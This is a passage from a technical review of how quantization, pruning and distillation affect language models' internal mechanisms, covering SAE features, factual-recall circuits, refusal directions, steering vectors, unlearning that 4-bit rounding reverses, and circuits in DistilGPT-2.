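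Deployed 4-bit models can also perform far better than the 4-bit results above suggest. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) describes models in NVFP4, a 4-bit format from Nvidia. For one of them, engineers kept the attention layers and the first and last two layers at 16 bits. They also retrained quantized models to match the output probabilities of the originals. One 7-billion-parameter model scored 73.0 on a mathematics competition before quantization, 69.4 after it and 71.7 after retraining. By contrast, simple 4-bit rounding raised Pythia's perplexity by 371 per cent. Other 4-bit models may therefore keep more than the 12 to 15 per cent of features reported above.

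Retraining trains the quantized model to match the original's outputs, which it might do by strengthening the old features or by using different ones, so better benchmark scores don't show what happened to the features.

Some behavioural evidence suggests that heavier quantization causes damage that ordinary text doesn't reveal. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that small models in GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers, can still write rare words after aggressive quantization but can no longer define them. The paper suggests that one blurred feature may be enough to produce a word, while a definition needs many features at once. If a definition needed ten independent features and each worked 95 per cent of the time, all ten would work together only about 60 per cent of the time. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by looking inside these models.

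For a particular alarm, the auditor can run the original and deployed copies on the same text and compare the feature's activations, rather than rely on averages from other models. This would show whether the feature still responds in the same places. The auditor should compare the activations' sizes as well as their correlation. If quantization reduced every activation by 40 per cent, the correlation would still be exactly 1, but an alarm set to sound at 10 would miss every case where the original model's activation was between 10 and about 16.7.

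## What happens to causal mechanisms when weights are rounded or removed

Comparing a feature's activations in the original and compressed models shows whether the feature still responds to the same text, but not whether the compressed model still uses it. The feature could respond as before even if the components that read it had stopped working. To find out, researchers have to intervene on the compressed model, for instance by copying in activations from an uncorrupted run and checking whether this restores the right answer.

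### Noisy mechanisms and broken ones

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, did this for factual recall, with prompts such as "The capital of France is". They used GPTQ to round Llama 3.1 8B to 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits, and checked their findings on three other models of similar size. The original Llama completed 7,777 facts correctly. At 4 bits it got 2,116 of these wrong, though the right answer usually stayed among its top candidates. At 2 bits it failed on nearly all of them, and tended to continue with "the" or a full stop.

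The team then copied the residual stream from the original model into the rounded one, one layer and one token at a time. In the 4-bit model, restoring the original values at the last token of the subject ("France") in the early layers raised the probability of the right answer, so the later layers, though also rounded, could still use a good signal. In the 2-bit model, the same repair did almost nothing. When the team set activations to zero instead, the 4-bit model depended on the same tokens and layers as the original, even for facts it got wrong, while the 2-bit model showed no clear pattern.

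Individual components differed in the same way. Each MLP neuron in Llama has a gate whose sign largely determines whether the neuron is active. At 2 bits, over 30 per cent of the gates had the wrong sign, and the MLPs' outputs had almost no similarity to the original's. At 4 bits, the outputs kept a cosine similarity of about 0.8, even in cases where the model failed. Zhou and colleagues call the 4-bit failure "signal degradation" because the mechanism persists but carries a noisier signal. They call the 2-bit failure "computation collapse" because the components no longer function. They found the same contrast with AWQ.

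A more abstract claim is sometimes less robust than a concrete one. When the weights were rounded to 4 bits, "the model can complete these 7,777 facts" became false, while "the model depends on the last token of the subject in its early layers" remained true. Rounding leaves every part of the model in place, so a claim about location can still hold when a claim about particular answers fails.

### Which repairs work

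If a mechanism is only noisy, reducing the noise or strengthening the signal should help. In Llama and Mistral, much of the damage arose in the first few layers, so Zhou and colleagues kept the first two at 8 bits. In Qwen and Gemma, the damage built up evenly, so they protected weights with extreme values in any layer. Neither repair raised the average above 4.25 bits per weight. To strengthen the signal, they then read off the model's provisional answer after each layer, picked the layer where confidence was highest, and amplified that layer's scores. The table shows how many facts each repair recovered out of those lost at 4 bits.

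| Model | 4 bits | With protected weights | With amplification too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 68% | 75% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 67% | 81% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 40% | 80% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 34% | 64% |

GPTQ's scores of zero make the repairs look somewhat better than they are, because the team selected facts that GPTQ had lost. Almost any other way of rounding would get some of them right by luck. AWQ, with no repair, recovered 28 per cent of the facts Llama had lost. The gains from repairing Llama are still far larger than that, but Gemma's 34 per cent may have little to do with protecting the right weights.

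None of this worked at 2 bits, and neither did EoRA, a method that adds a small correction matrix to compensate for rounding errors. Rounding only Llama's first two layers to 2 bits cut accuracy from 100 to 42 per cent on facts that the 4-bit model had kept. Rounding the first six cut it to 2.5 per cent, although the other 26 layers had full precision. When Zhou and colleagues instead kept the early layers precise, the signal stopped resembling the original model's as soon as it entered the 2-bit layers. These results support the distinction, because cleaning a signal can only help if the components that receive it still work. Zhou and colleagues think that a collapsed model would need retraining.

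The distinction doesn't depend strictly on the number of bits, and it doesn't measure how much harm a user would notice. Llama's internal signals at 3 bits looked more like those at 4 bits than those at 2, but its accuracy on school mathematics problems was only 10 per cent, compared with 51 per cent at 4 bits and 57 per cent in the original model. A long calculation can fail even if each step is only slightly less reliable.

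A failed repair doesn't prove that a mechanism has collapsed. In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) rounded activations instead of weights. This impaired retrieval, the ability to look up something earlier in the text. Using patching, they traced the loss to a few dozen attention heads, with no single head responsible. They tried five ways to repair or explain the damage, including keeping those heads at 8 bits, but none worked. Random noise of the same size caused damage through the same heads, which looks more like a degraded signal than a broken component.

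They also found that errors of the same size can have different effects. Unless engineers rotate the activations before rounding them, a few large values make the rounding step so coarse that most of the others become zero. Losing much of the signal in this systematic way harmed retrieval far more than adding random noise of equal size.

### Refusal, steering and probes

Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction in the residual stream largely mediates whether a chat model refuses harmful requests. Chhabra and Khalili (2025) tested compressed copies of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B and found that one direction still mediated refusal in every copy (*Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*).

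Quantization hardly changed that direction. After quantization, it had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original, and the best layer and token for reading it stayed the same. Pruning half the weights changed the best layer or token in four of five models, and the similarity to the original direction ranged from 0.34 to 0.90.

The low similarities probably exaggerate how much the direction changed. When the best place to read the direction moves, the comparison is between directions from different layers or tokens, which could differ even within the original model. The one pruned model whose best place stayed the same had the highest similarity, 0.90. Comparing both models at both places would distinguish a change in the direction from a change in where it is read.

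Chhabra and Khalili attribute the lower safety of pruned models to these shifts, but their results support this only weakly. One pruned Llama 2 had a similarity of 0.35 and was about as safe as the original on most tests, while the pruned Llama 3 with a similarity of 0.90 became clearly less safe. Their repair method gives better evidence that the direction matters. Strengthening the original refusal direction in the pruned models' weights made them safer on most tests without a significant loss on general benchmarks, so the pruned models could evidently still respond to that direction.

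Steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, are also stable under quantization. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) extracted vectors for sentiment and for length of reasoning from four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, then extracted them again after rounding the models' weights. The old and new vectors had cosine similarities of 0.989 to 0.998 at 8 bits and 0.945 to 0.990 in NF4, a 4-bit format. Even at 0.945, a push along the old vector moves activations 94.5 per cent as far in the new vector's direction as an equal push along the new vector would, and moves them sideways by about a third of the length of the push.

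Bhandari and Wade always steered each model with its own vector. In *One Vector or Many?*, Makarov (2026) tested what engineers are more likely to do, which is to fit the steering on the original model and apply it to the quantized copy. In two 2-billion-parameter models steered away from toxic text, reusing the original fit on an NF4 copy did not significantly increase toxicity compared with refitting.

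These directions seem sturdier than the many SAE features that degrade at 4 bits, though the studies used different models and quantizers. Averaging may partly explain this. Researchers usually find such a direction by subtracting the mean activation on one set of texts from the mean on another. With 128 texts in each set, independent noise in each mean is about 11 times smaller than in a single activation, and any error common to both sets cancels.

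Quantization can damage other parts of a model even when a direction stays stable. NF4 reduced Mistral's accuracy on mathematics problems from 54.5 to 36.5 per cent before any steering, although its steering vectors barely changed direction.

Probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations, have also held up well. *NeuroFilter* (2026) reports that probes for detecting privacy attacks worked about equally well at 4, 8 and 16 bits, but that most lost accuracy when moved from a base model to its instruction-tuned version. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that smaller numerical changes, in precision and in how many prompts are processed together, altered fewer than one in a thousand probe classifications on prompts. On text the model was generating, classifications changed almost only where the text had also changed.

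### Unlearning that rounding undoes

Unlearning methods adjust a trained model so that it forgets particular data, such as copyrighted books, without retraining it from scratch. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that quantization can restore the forgotten data. Models unlearned with methods designed to preserve their usefulness on other tasks retained an average of 21 per cent of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83 per cent after 4-bit rounding. The table shows results for one method applied to the Harry Potter novels. The scores measure how closely a model's continuation of a passage matches the real text, with 100 for a perfect match.

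| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the novels | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Then made to forget them | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Trained without them | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |

The last row is a control, a model trained without the novels. Rounding did not help it reproduce them, so the recovered text must come from what training on the novels left in the weights.

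This happens because unlearning changes each weight very little, to avoid harming other abilities. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the largest weight is 200, so weights are rounded to multiples of 25 at 4 bits and of about 1.6 at 8 bits. If unlearning moves another weight from 30 to 34, both values round to 25 at 4 bits and the change disappears. At 8 bits, they round to about 29.7 and 34.4, so the change survives. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that after standard unlearning, over 99.9 per cent of weights had the same 4-bit value as before.

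A small change to the weights had therefore hidden the mechanism without removing it. The model's failure to recite the novels at full precision did not show that it had lost what it needed to recite them. The result doesn't show exactly what the change did inside the network, but it might have blocked one essential step and left the others intact. Whatever it did, anyone who wants the knowledge gone has reason to test how small a further change would restore it.

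This suggests making larger changes in fewer places. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and updated only the modules most relevant to the unwanted data. In the case above, the 4-bit score fell from 75.6 to 16.4, but the model's score on related material it should have kept also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5. Barros (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, instead trained a small set of added weights to produce the forgetting, and the 4-bit models scored up to 7.9 points higher on what they should have kept. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) comes closest to addressing the underlying problem. It describes searching for weights that can be changed slightly, by rounding or otherwise, while the data stays forgotten.

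Attempts to make unlearning survive rounding have only partly succeeded so far. Khan and Sohel (2026) tested seven methods in *DurableUn*, and none combined strong forgetting, high usefulness and resistance to 4-bit rounding. *KUDA* (2026), which unlearns by shifting the model's internal representations, reports that 4-bit rounding did not consistently restore the forgotten knowledge, though it did reduce the model's usefulness somewhat. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), rounding raised word-for-word recall of news articles only from 1.1 to 5.8, compared with 20.1 for a rounded model retrained without those articles.

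### Training a behaviour into a smaller circuit

Unlearning can change a model's behaviour while leaving most of the mechanism in place. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, tried to do the opposite, keeping a behaviour but concentrating it in fewer connections so that researchers could check them more thoroughly. The procedure repeats four steps:

1. Estimate how much each connection between components contributes to the behaviour.
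2. Cut the weakest 30 per cent, replacing what they carry with values from a similar prompt that has a different answer.
3. Train a small set of added weights until the remaining connections reproduce the original model's output probabilities as closely as possible.
4. Keep the cut if accuracy on the task falls by no more than 5 percentage points and perplexity on other text rises by no more than 5 per cent. Otherwise undo it and try a smaller one.

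Senthil Kumar applied this to four simple tasks in eight models. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the resulting circuit was smaller than the best one a standard search found in the unmodified weights, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Without training, the same procedure produced larger circuits in 29 combinations, so most of the reduction came from changing the model.

The condensed circuits' outputs stayed close to those of the original models. They chose the same answer in a median of 96.5 per cent of cases. The median Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is 0 when they are identical, was 0.215. At that value, tokens sampled from the original model get about 24 per cent more probability from it than from the circuit, on a geometric average.

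A harder test is whether a circuit predicts the original model's mistakes. Senthil Kumar ranked questions by the circuit's confidence and calculated the probability that a question the original model got wrong would rank as less certain than one it got right. Guessing would score 0.5. In the 11 combinations with enough mistakes to test, the condensed circuits had a median of 0.894, above the 0.645 for circuits of equal size from the unmodified weights but below the 0.981 for full-size circuits from those weights.

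This test can't show that the condensed circuit works the same way as the original. Step 3 trains it to copy the original's probabilities, including the low confidence that often accompanies mistakes, and a network with a different mechanism could learn to copy them too. The circuits that Wang and colleagues mapped for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small allow a more direct comparison.

| Measure | Condensed circuit | Circuit from the unmodified weights |
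|---|---|---|
| Connections | 58 | 256 |
| Attention heads | 24 | 61 |
| Wang and colleagues' 26 heads included | 17 | 25 |
| Divergence from the original's outputs | 0.056 | 0.50 |
| S-inhibition swaps with the predicted result | 93.0% | 73.5% |

The last row gives the interchange-intervention accuracy for the signal that the S-inhibition heads send to the name-movers. In the full, unmodified GPT-2 small, this accuracy was only 64.5 per cent, so the condensed circuit follows the published algorithm more closely than the full model does, perhaps because the circuit has fewer other routes to the answer.

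That makes it an explanation of the adapted model, as Senthil Kumar also writes, but it is still informative about the original. In the median case, the original model's circuit contained every connection in the condensed circuit, so condensation mostly kept connections that already mattered. But the condensed circuit doesn't show that so few connections are enough in the original model. When Senthil Kumar cut the original model's circuit for this task to the same number of connections, its accuracy fell to chance in two of three runs. The condensed circuit also has no previous-token heads, which GPT-2 small uses in one of its two ways of detecting a repeated name, so it leaves out part of how the original model does the task.

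## What a distilled student keeps of its teacher's mechanisms

Unlike condensation, which changes a network's own circuit, distillation trains a separate student network. A six-layer student has no layer 9, but it may still have a part that does the same job as a head in its teacher's layer 9. To find out, researchers need a rule for which parts of the two networks to compare.

### What distillation trains a student to match

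A student learns from all of the teacher's output probabilities, not only from its top answer. Both networks turn their logits *z* into probabilities with

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

where the temperature *T* evens out the probabilities as it rises. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at *T* = 1, but 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at *T* = 2, which makes it easier for the student to learn how the teacher ranks the wrong answers. Training then reduces the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

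loss = average over texts of Σᵢ *p*ᵢ(teacher) × log(*p*ᵢ(teacher) / *p*ᵢ(student))

This formula depends only on outputs. On the indirect object task, one student might avoid the position where the repeated name appeared while another avoids the name itself, but they have the same loss wherever they give the same probabilities. Training also covers only a sample of the possible inputs.

The choice of distillation data can determine what the student learns. In *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, Wu, Lubana and colleagues trained teachers to tell whether certain bits in a string contained an odd or even number of ones (their parity). A control bit determined which bits counted. In the distillation data, they added two more bits whose parity could also give the answer. The teacher's outputs indicated the right answer but not which bits it came from. When the shortcut worked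 in every example, the students never learned the harder rule their teacher used. When it failed in some examples, they learned the rule, but more slowly when those examples were rarer.

In experiments with images, a student could learn a cue that its teacher had never used. The teacher had learned to classify pictures by the position of a small box of random pixels. The distillation images also contained items of clothing that matched the box, so the student learned to use the clothing to predict the teacher's answers.

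Wu and colleagues define a mechanism by how a network responds to altered inputs, so their results concern behaviour and don't show what happens to heads and circuits. They also tried two other losses. Matching how the outputs respond to small changes in the input helped students learn the harder parity rule faster. Aligning the two networks' late features brought the students' outputs closest to the teachers' in the image experiments, but lowered accuracy by around 40 per cent.

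### Counting in GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2

*Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) examined the internal mechanisms of a teacher, GPT-2 small, and its student, DistilGPT-2, which Hugging Face released in 2019. The student has six layers instead of twelve, but the same number of heads per layer and the same residual stream width.

The task was to continue a number sequence hidden among other words, as in "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." The correct number led the last number in the prompt by an average of 6.12 logits in the teacher and 3.75 in the student. Each model's circuit consisted of the heads and MLPs that, when ablated one at a time, reduced this lead by at least 20 per cent. These components alone preserved about 80 per cent of the lead in both models, and ablating them together made both models slightly prefer the wrong number.

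The researchers then matched heads by comparing attention patterns, and checked their roles with patching and probes.

| Role | Teacher's head | Student's head | Lead lost without it: teacher | Lead lost without it: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relate each number to the one before | 1.5 | None found | 28% | – |
| Detect the numbers | 4.4 | 2.4 | 33% | 88% |
| Move them to the last token | 7.11 | 3.11 | 42% | 73% |
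| Find the next number | 9.1 | 4.1 | 35% | 78% |

The teacher's MLPs 9 and 10 both resembled the student's MLP 4, so Haskins and Adams concluded that the student had merged them. They found no counterpart in the student for the teacher's MLP 8, which slightly favoured repeating the last number. They suggested that distillation filtered out this unhelpful behaviour.

They also conclude that the student relies more heavily on fewer parts. That seems right, but the percentages exaggerate the difference because the student starts with a smaller logit lead. Ablating the head that moves the numbers reduces the teacher's lead by about 2.5 logits and the student's by about 2.7. The gap is wider for the other two matched heads, the one that detects numbers (2.0 for the teacher, 3.3 for the student) and the one that finds the next number (2.1 and 2.9).

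The pattern also appears in two other teacher-student pairs, BERT with DistilBERT and Llama 3.1 8B with Minitron 4B. The table gives the average loss from ablating a single component on the number task.

| Pair | Teacher | Student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small and DistilGPT-2 | 3.1% | 12.2% | 4.0 |
| BERT and DistilBERT | 6.3% | 16.9% | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Minitron 4B | 0.8% | 2.2% | 2.6 |

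Each student has half as many components as its teacher, so the average effect per component would roughly double even if the same total effect were spread just as evenly. All three ratios are above 2, so some concentration remains after accounting for the number of components. Part of it may again come from the students' weaker starting performance, though not in the Llama pair, where the student had the larger lead.

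### Two verdicts on indirect objects

Two studies of GPT-2 small and its distilled student, DistilGPT-2, seem to disagree about the indirect object task. *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) reports that the circuit collapsed completely. GPT-2 small preferred the right name in 94.8 per cent of 1,000 prompts, and DistilGPT-2 in only 35.2 per cent. Guessing would score 50 per cent, so the student tends to favour the repeated name. In an appendix, Haskins and Adams describe several heads on this task that the student seems to have copied effectively, and they give the pair an alignment score of 0.92 out of 1.

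But their measurements of behaviour agree. In another appendix, Haskins and Adams report an average lead for the right name of 3.26 logits in the teacher and −0.29 in the student. Faumi and Sumanathilaka found 2.94 and −0.47.

The studies differ in what they count as a match between heads. Haskins and Adams compared attention patterns and found that the student had a previous-token head almost identical to the teacher's, a noisier duplicate-token head, and fainter versions of an induction head and a name-mover. Faumi and Sumanathilaka tested whether the student's closest matches attend more to the indirect object than to the subject, as name-movers must, and found that none did. A head can have an attention pattern roughly like a name-mover's and still attend too weakly to the right name to produce the answer.

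The alignment score of 0.92 is less impressive than it looks. For each teacher component, Haskins and Adams find the most similar student component and compute

*S* × (1 − |*I*(teacher) − *I*(student)|)

where *S* is the similarity of their activations and *I* is each one's effect on the task, as a fraction of the largest effect in its model. The score is the average over all components. GPT-2 small has 156 of them, counting heads and MLPs. Suppose that 150 do nothing for the task in either model and have a similarity of 0.95, while the six that matter have matches with no effect at all, and that each of those six has an *I* of 1. The score would still be 150 × 0.95 / 156, or 0.91. Even GPT-2 small and DistilBERT, which is the student of a different model, scored 0.77 on number sequences.

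### The greater-than circuit

Faumi and Sumanathilaka found a better outcome on a task about dates. After a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", a model should put its probability on endings above 32. GPT-2 small gave such endings a total probability of 0.855. DistilGPT-2 gave them 0.750, or 87.7 per cent as much, which the paper presents as the share of performance that the student recovered. This figure describes the whole student, not a circuit isolated inside it. It also somewhat overstates the recovery, because a model that ignored the starting year would still put some probability on later years.

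Head 9.1 in the teacher and head 4.1 in the student both attend to the last two digits of the starting year, and their attention patterns have an average correlation of 0.945. Haskins and Adams matched the same two heads on number sequences. Faumi and Sumanathilaka say the student actively remapped the comparison from layer 9 to layer 4. They suggest that a circuit survives if its critical steps fit within the student's depth, and that the indirect object circuit was too long to fit.

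### Heads that were there from the start

A simpler explanation for head 4.1 is that engineers copied it from the teacher when they initialized the student. Hugging Face's *Distil* (2019), the notes published with the training code, advises starting a student from a few of its teacher's layers, as the company did for DistilBERT, and reports that the same method produced DistilGPT-2. *A Short Study on Compressing Decoder-Based Language Models* (Li, El Mesbahi and colleagues, 2021) lists the layers copied into DistilBERT as 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11. Neither source lists the layers for DistilGPT-2. Faumi and Sumanathilaka write that it began with every other teacher layer, which could also mean 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10.

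The matched heads strongly favour the DistilBERT list. Under that list, the student's layers 2, 3 and 4 began as GPT-2's layers 4, 7 and 9, and each head kept its number within the layer. The student's heads 2.4, 3.11 and 4.1 would therefore have started as GPT-2's 4.4, 7.11 and 9.1. Haskins and Adams found exactly these pairs by comparing attention patterns. The previous-token heads they matched on the indirect object task, GPT-2's 4.11 and the student's 2.11, also fit. If head numbers were unrelated, the chance of all four pairs matching would be 1 in 12⁴, or about 1 in 20,000.

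A broader comparison of attention supports the same conclusion. Faumi and Sumanathilaka paired the layers in proportion to depth, which by their list gives teacher layers 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11 again, although one of their tables has 6 and 8 in place of 7 and 9. With this pairing, same-numbered heads had an average similarity of 0.894, compared with 0.631 when layers were paired by number. There is no reason to expect two separately trained networks to have their heads in the same order.

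So training probably kept the comparison head where it was, though it changed the head somewhat. On number sequences, the five highest-scoring tokens for the teacher's head 9.1 include the next number 87 per cent of the time and the last number 59 per cent of the time. For the student's head 4.1, the figures are 97 and 4 per cent. This is good evidence that a mechanism can survive distillation and even become more specialised, but it isn't evidence that a student will rebuild one by imitating outputs.

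The choice of copied layers also explains why the student lacks the parts that Haskins and Adams thought it had discarded. Head 1.5 and MLP 8 are in layers 1 and 8, which weren't copied. BERT has a similar head, also in layer 1, which DistilBERT's engineers left out. Haskins and Adams took the lack of a counterpart in DistilBERT as a sign that students in general tend to drop the function. In both students, the function was probably missing before training began, and training didn't restore it.

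Copying the teacher's layers doesn't explain some of the results. The student's MLP 4 would have begun as a copy of the teacher's MLP 9, yet it ended slightly more similar to MLP 10 (0.69 against 0.63). It may have taken on some of the missing layer's function, although the teacher's two MLPs might already have been alike. In the BERT pair, whose copied layers are known, Haskins and Adams matched BERT's heads 4.2 and 4.0 with DistilBERT's 1.9 and 0.0, although those heads had been copied to 2.2 and 2.0. Either the functions moved to other heads, or attention patterns were a poor way to match heads in two models that could barely do the task.

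### Which heads count as missing

Faumi and Sumanathilaka treat every head above layer 5, including all the name-movers, as absent from the student. If the student was initialized with the DistilBERT layers, it started with copies of 13 of the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues mapped.

| Class | Copied heads, with their place in the student | Heads with no copy |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1 → 0.1, 0.10 → 0.10 | 3.0 |
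| Previous-token | 2.2 → 1.2, 4.11 → 2.11 | None |
| Induction | None | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3 → 3.3, 7.9 → 3.9 | 8.6, 8.10 |
| Name-mover | 9.6 → 4.6, 9.9 → 4.9 | 10.0 |
| Negative name-mover | 11.10 → 5.10 | 10.7 |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0 → 4.0, 9.7 → 4.7, 11.2 → 5.2, 11.9 → 5.9 | 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10 |

Matching by number also affects the heads that Faumi and Sumanathilaka did test. They patched seven heads across the student's six layers, which restored almost none of the right name's lead. Only the two in layer 0 would have come from the GPT-2 heads with the same numbers. For instance, they tested the student's 4.11 as a previous-token head, but it would have begun as a copy of GPT-2's 9.11. The copy of GPT-2's previous-token head is the student's 2.11, which Haskins and Adams found nearly unchanged.

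Even the looser matches make sense if we consider which teacher heads the student's heads would descend from. Haskins and Adams paired the teacher's name-mover 9.9 with the student's 5.2, which would descend from the backup name-mover 11.2. They paired the teacher's induction head 5.5 with the student's 3.10, which would descend from 7.10, another head that Faumi and Sumanathilaka count as an induction head. Of the heads Haskins and Adams matched on this task, only the duplicate-token head has no such explanation.

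The verdict on a mechanism therefore depends on the correspondence, the rule for matching parts.

| Part of GPT-2 small | Matched by number | Matched by ancestry | Matched by function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison head 9.1 | Absent | Began at 4.1 | Present at 4.1 |
| Name-movers 9.6 and 9.9 | Absent | Began at 4.6 and 4.9 | No head found that favours the right name |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | At 4.11 | Began at 2.11 | Present at 2.11 |

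A layer's number is the weakest guide to finding a teacher's mechanism in the student, because you can't tell from it where the layer's weights came from. Knowing which teacher layer the weights were copied from is a good guide to where to look first, but a copied head may do something different after training, or may no longer receive the inputs it needs. Only a functional test can show whether the mechanism still works.

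Faumi and Sumanathilaka found that head 1.5 contributes strongly to the date task in both models, with patching scores of 0.557 in the teacher and 0.465 in the student. This fits the heads' numbering better than their ancestry, because the student's 1.5 should descend from GPT-2's 2.5. The student's head could have learned the role during training, but the paper's table gives scores for only two heads in each model, so it's hard to tell whether 1.5 is special in the student or whether its neighbours would score about as well.

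### Why the student prefers the wrong name

If the student began with two name-movers, something other than their absence must explain its failure. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest, without testing it, that the student simply favours names that occur often. The list of copied heads may explain why. The student would have started with none of the induction heads and only half of the S-inhibition heads, which in GPT-2 small turn the name-movers away from the repeated name. A network that can copy names but can't suppress the repeated one might well prefer "John", which appears twice.

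Researchers could test this by patching the teacher's S-inhibition signal into the student, near heads 4.6 and 4.9, and checking whether the student then predicts "Mary". If it does, the name-movers survived but lost their input. Otherwise, the fault is probably in the name-movers themselves or in how they read the signal.

This account is also an alternative to the idea that the indirect object circuit was too long for six layers. The student would have inherited a layer 9 head that the date task depends on, but not the indirect object circuit's links in layers 5, 6, 8 and 10. Both explanations fit the two circuits. But Adhikari's one-layer transformer solved a symbolic version of the indirect object task, so six layers should be enough for the task, though perhaps not for GPT-2's way of doing it.

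An experiment by Li and colleagues nearly separates the two. They built six-layer versions of GPT-2 from different sets of copied layers and trained them as ordinary language models, with no teacher. The table gives their perplexity on Wikipedia text before any fine-tuning.

| Six-layer model | Copied layers | Share of training texts used | Hours of training | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | Probably 0, 2, 4, 7, 9, 11 | 100% | 768 | 45.3 |
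| No teacher | 0, 2, 4, 7, 9, 11 | 50% | 38 | 46.9 |
| No teacher | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 50% | 35 | 45.2 |

By this measure, copied layers and ordinary training were about as good as distillation. But DistilGPT-2 kept a small advantage after all three models were fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, with a perplexity of 21.1 against about 22.6 for the others.

Li and colleagues didn't look for circuits, but the two models they trained without a teacher have the same depth and different ancestors. If the comparison head appeared at 4.1 only in the model that inherited layer 9, inheritance would explain it. If both models had such a head somewhere, that would suggest training can rebuild it. Finding the head in either model would also show that distillation isn't needed to preserve it.

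Haskins and Adams's other teacher-student pairs don't show what a student can learn from outputs alone either. Engineers made Minitron by deleting 16 of Llama's 32 layers and training the rest on the teacher's outputs, so all three students probably started with weights from their teachers. A student that started with random weights would be a better test.

### Directions in a student that shares its teacher's coordinates

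A student's copied layers read and write the residual stream in the teacher's coordinates, so a direction found in the teacher is more likely to be meaningful in that student than in a separately trained network. Faumi and Sumanathilaka averaged each model's activations over the tokens of a text and compared the averages directly. With layers paired by depth, the mean cosine similarity was 0.977, higher than unrelated coordinate systems would normally give. The DistilBERT training command in Hugging Face's notes includes a cosine loss, which helps align the student's hidden vectors with the teacher's. If DistilGPT-2 was trained with this loss too, some of the similarity may come from the loss rather than the copying.

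Individual features carried over less well. When Faumi and Sumanathilaka applied GPT-2's SAEs unchanged to the student, feature activations in the middle and last layers had a correlation of only about 0.53 with the teacher's and were roughly half as strong. An alarm moved from teacher to student would therefore need at least a lower threshold, and many alarms would still respond to the wrong texts. The student's last layer, layer 5, corresponds to layer 11 of the teacher. Pairing it with the teacher's layer 5 instead gave a correlation of 0.09, which would wrongly suggest that almost nothing had survived.

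A frozen dictionary can't reveal features that only the student has. Baek and Tegmark (2025) looked for these in distilled reasoning models with a sparse crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for two models. According to summaries by Haskins and Adams and by Faumi and Sumanathilaka, distillation reshaped the models' features and produced directions unique to the students, which were associated with specialised reasoning.

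Whether a feature counts as unique depends on which models are compared. Developers often make a reasoning model by fine-tuning an existing model on solutions written by a stronger teacher model. A feature that was absent before fine-tuning can still be present in the teacher. A crosscoder's dictionary also varies with its random start, so a unique feature is more convincing if it reappears when researchers retrain the crosscoder from a different one.

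### Transferring a circuit on purpose

In *Circuit Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) added a term to the loss that compares the internals of the teacher and the student. The teacher was a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and the students had 1 billion and 3 billion. In one task, the model names the object in a given box, as in Rai and colleagues' experiments. In another, it answers questions about what a character in a story believes.

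Earlier research had already located relevant circuits for both tasks. Wadhwa and colleagues paired each head in the student's circuit with one in the teacher's, then trained only the student's circuit heads to minimise

loss = task loss + 0.5 × Σ (1 − CKA(student's head, teacher's head))

where the sum runs over the pairs. CKA, or centred kernel alignment, measures whether two heads treat the same inputs as similar. It takes a batch of inputs, works out how alike each pair of inputs looks in one head's outputs, does the same for the other head, and compares the two sets of similarities. The result is 1 for perfect agreement. Rotating or uniformly rescaling a head's outputs makes no difference, so the two heads don't need the same coordinates or even the same size.

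The rule for pairing heads is cruder. Wadhwa and colleagues compare how much accuracy drops when they ablate each head, but they measure both drops from the student's normal accuracy:

|(student's normal − student's ablated) − (student's normal − teacher's ablated)| = |teacher's ablated − student's ablated|

The student's normal accuracy cancels out, so the rule pairs heads whose removal leaves the two models equally accurate. In the box task, the teacher scores 85 per cent and the smaller student 68. If removing a student head lowers accuracy by 8 points and removing a teacher head lowers it by 25, the rule would pair them, since both models end up at 60 per cent. The rule could therefore pair two heads with entirely different functions.

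The pairing nevertheless seems to have helped. These are the results for the larger student, as percentages of correct answers.

| Training | Boxes | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 58 |
| Whole student, teacher's answers only | 78 | 63 |
| Circuit heads, teacher's answers only | 77 | 62 |
| Circuit heads, randomly paired | 63 | 49 |
| Circuit heads, whole layers aligned | 79 | 63 |
| Circuit heads, paired by ablation | 82 | 65 |
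| Teacher | 85 | 76 |

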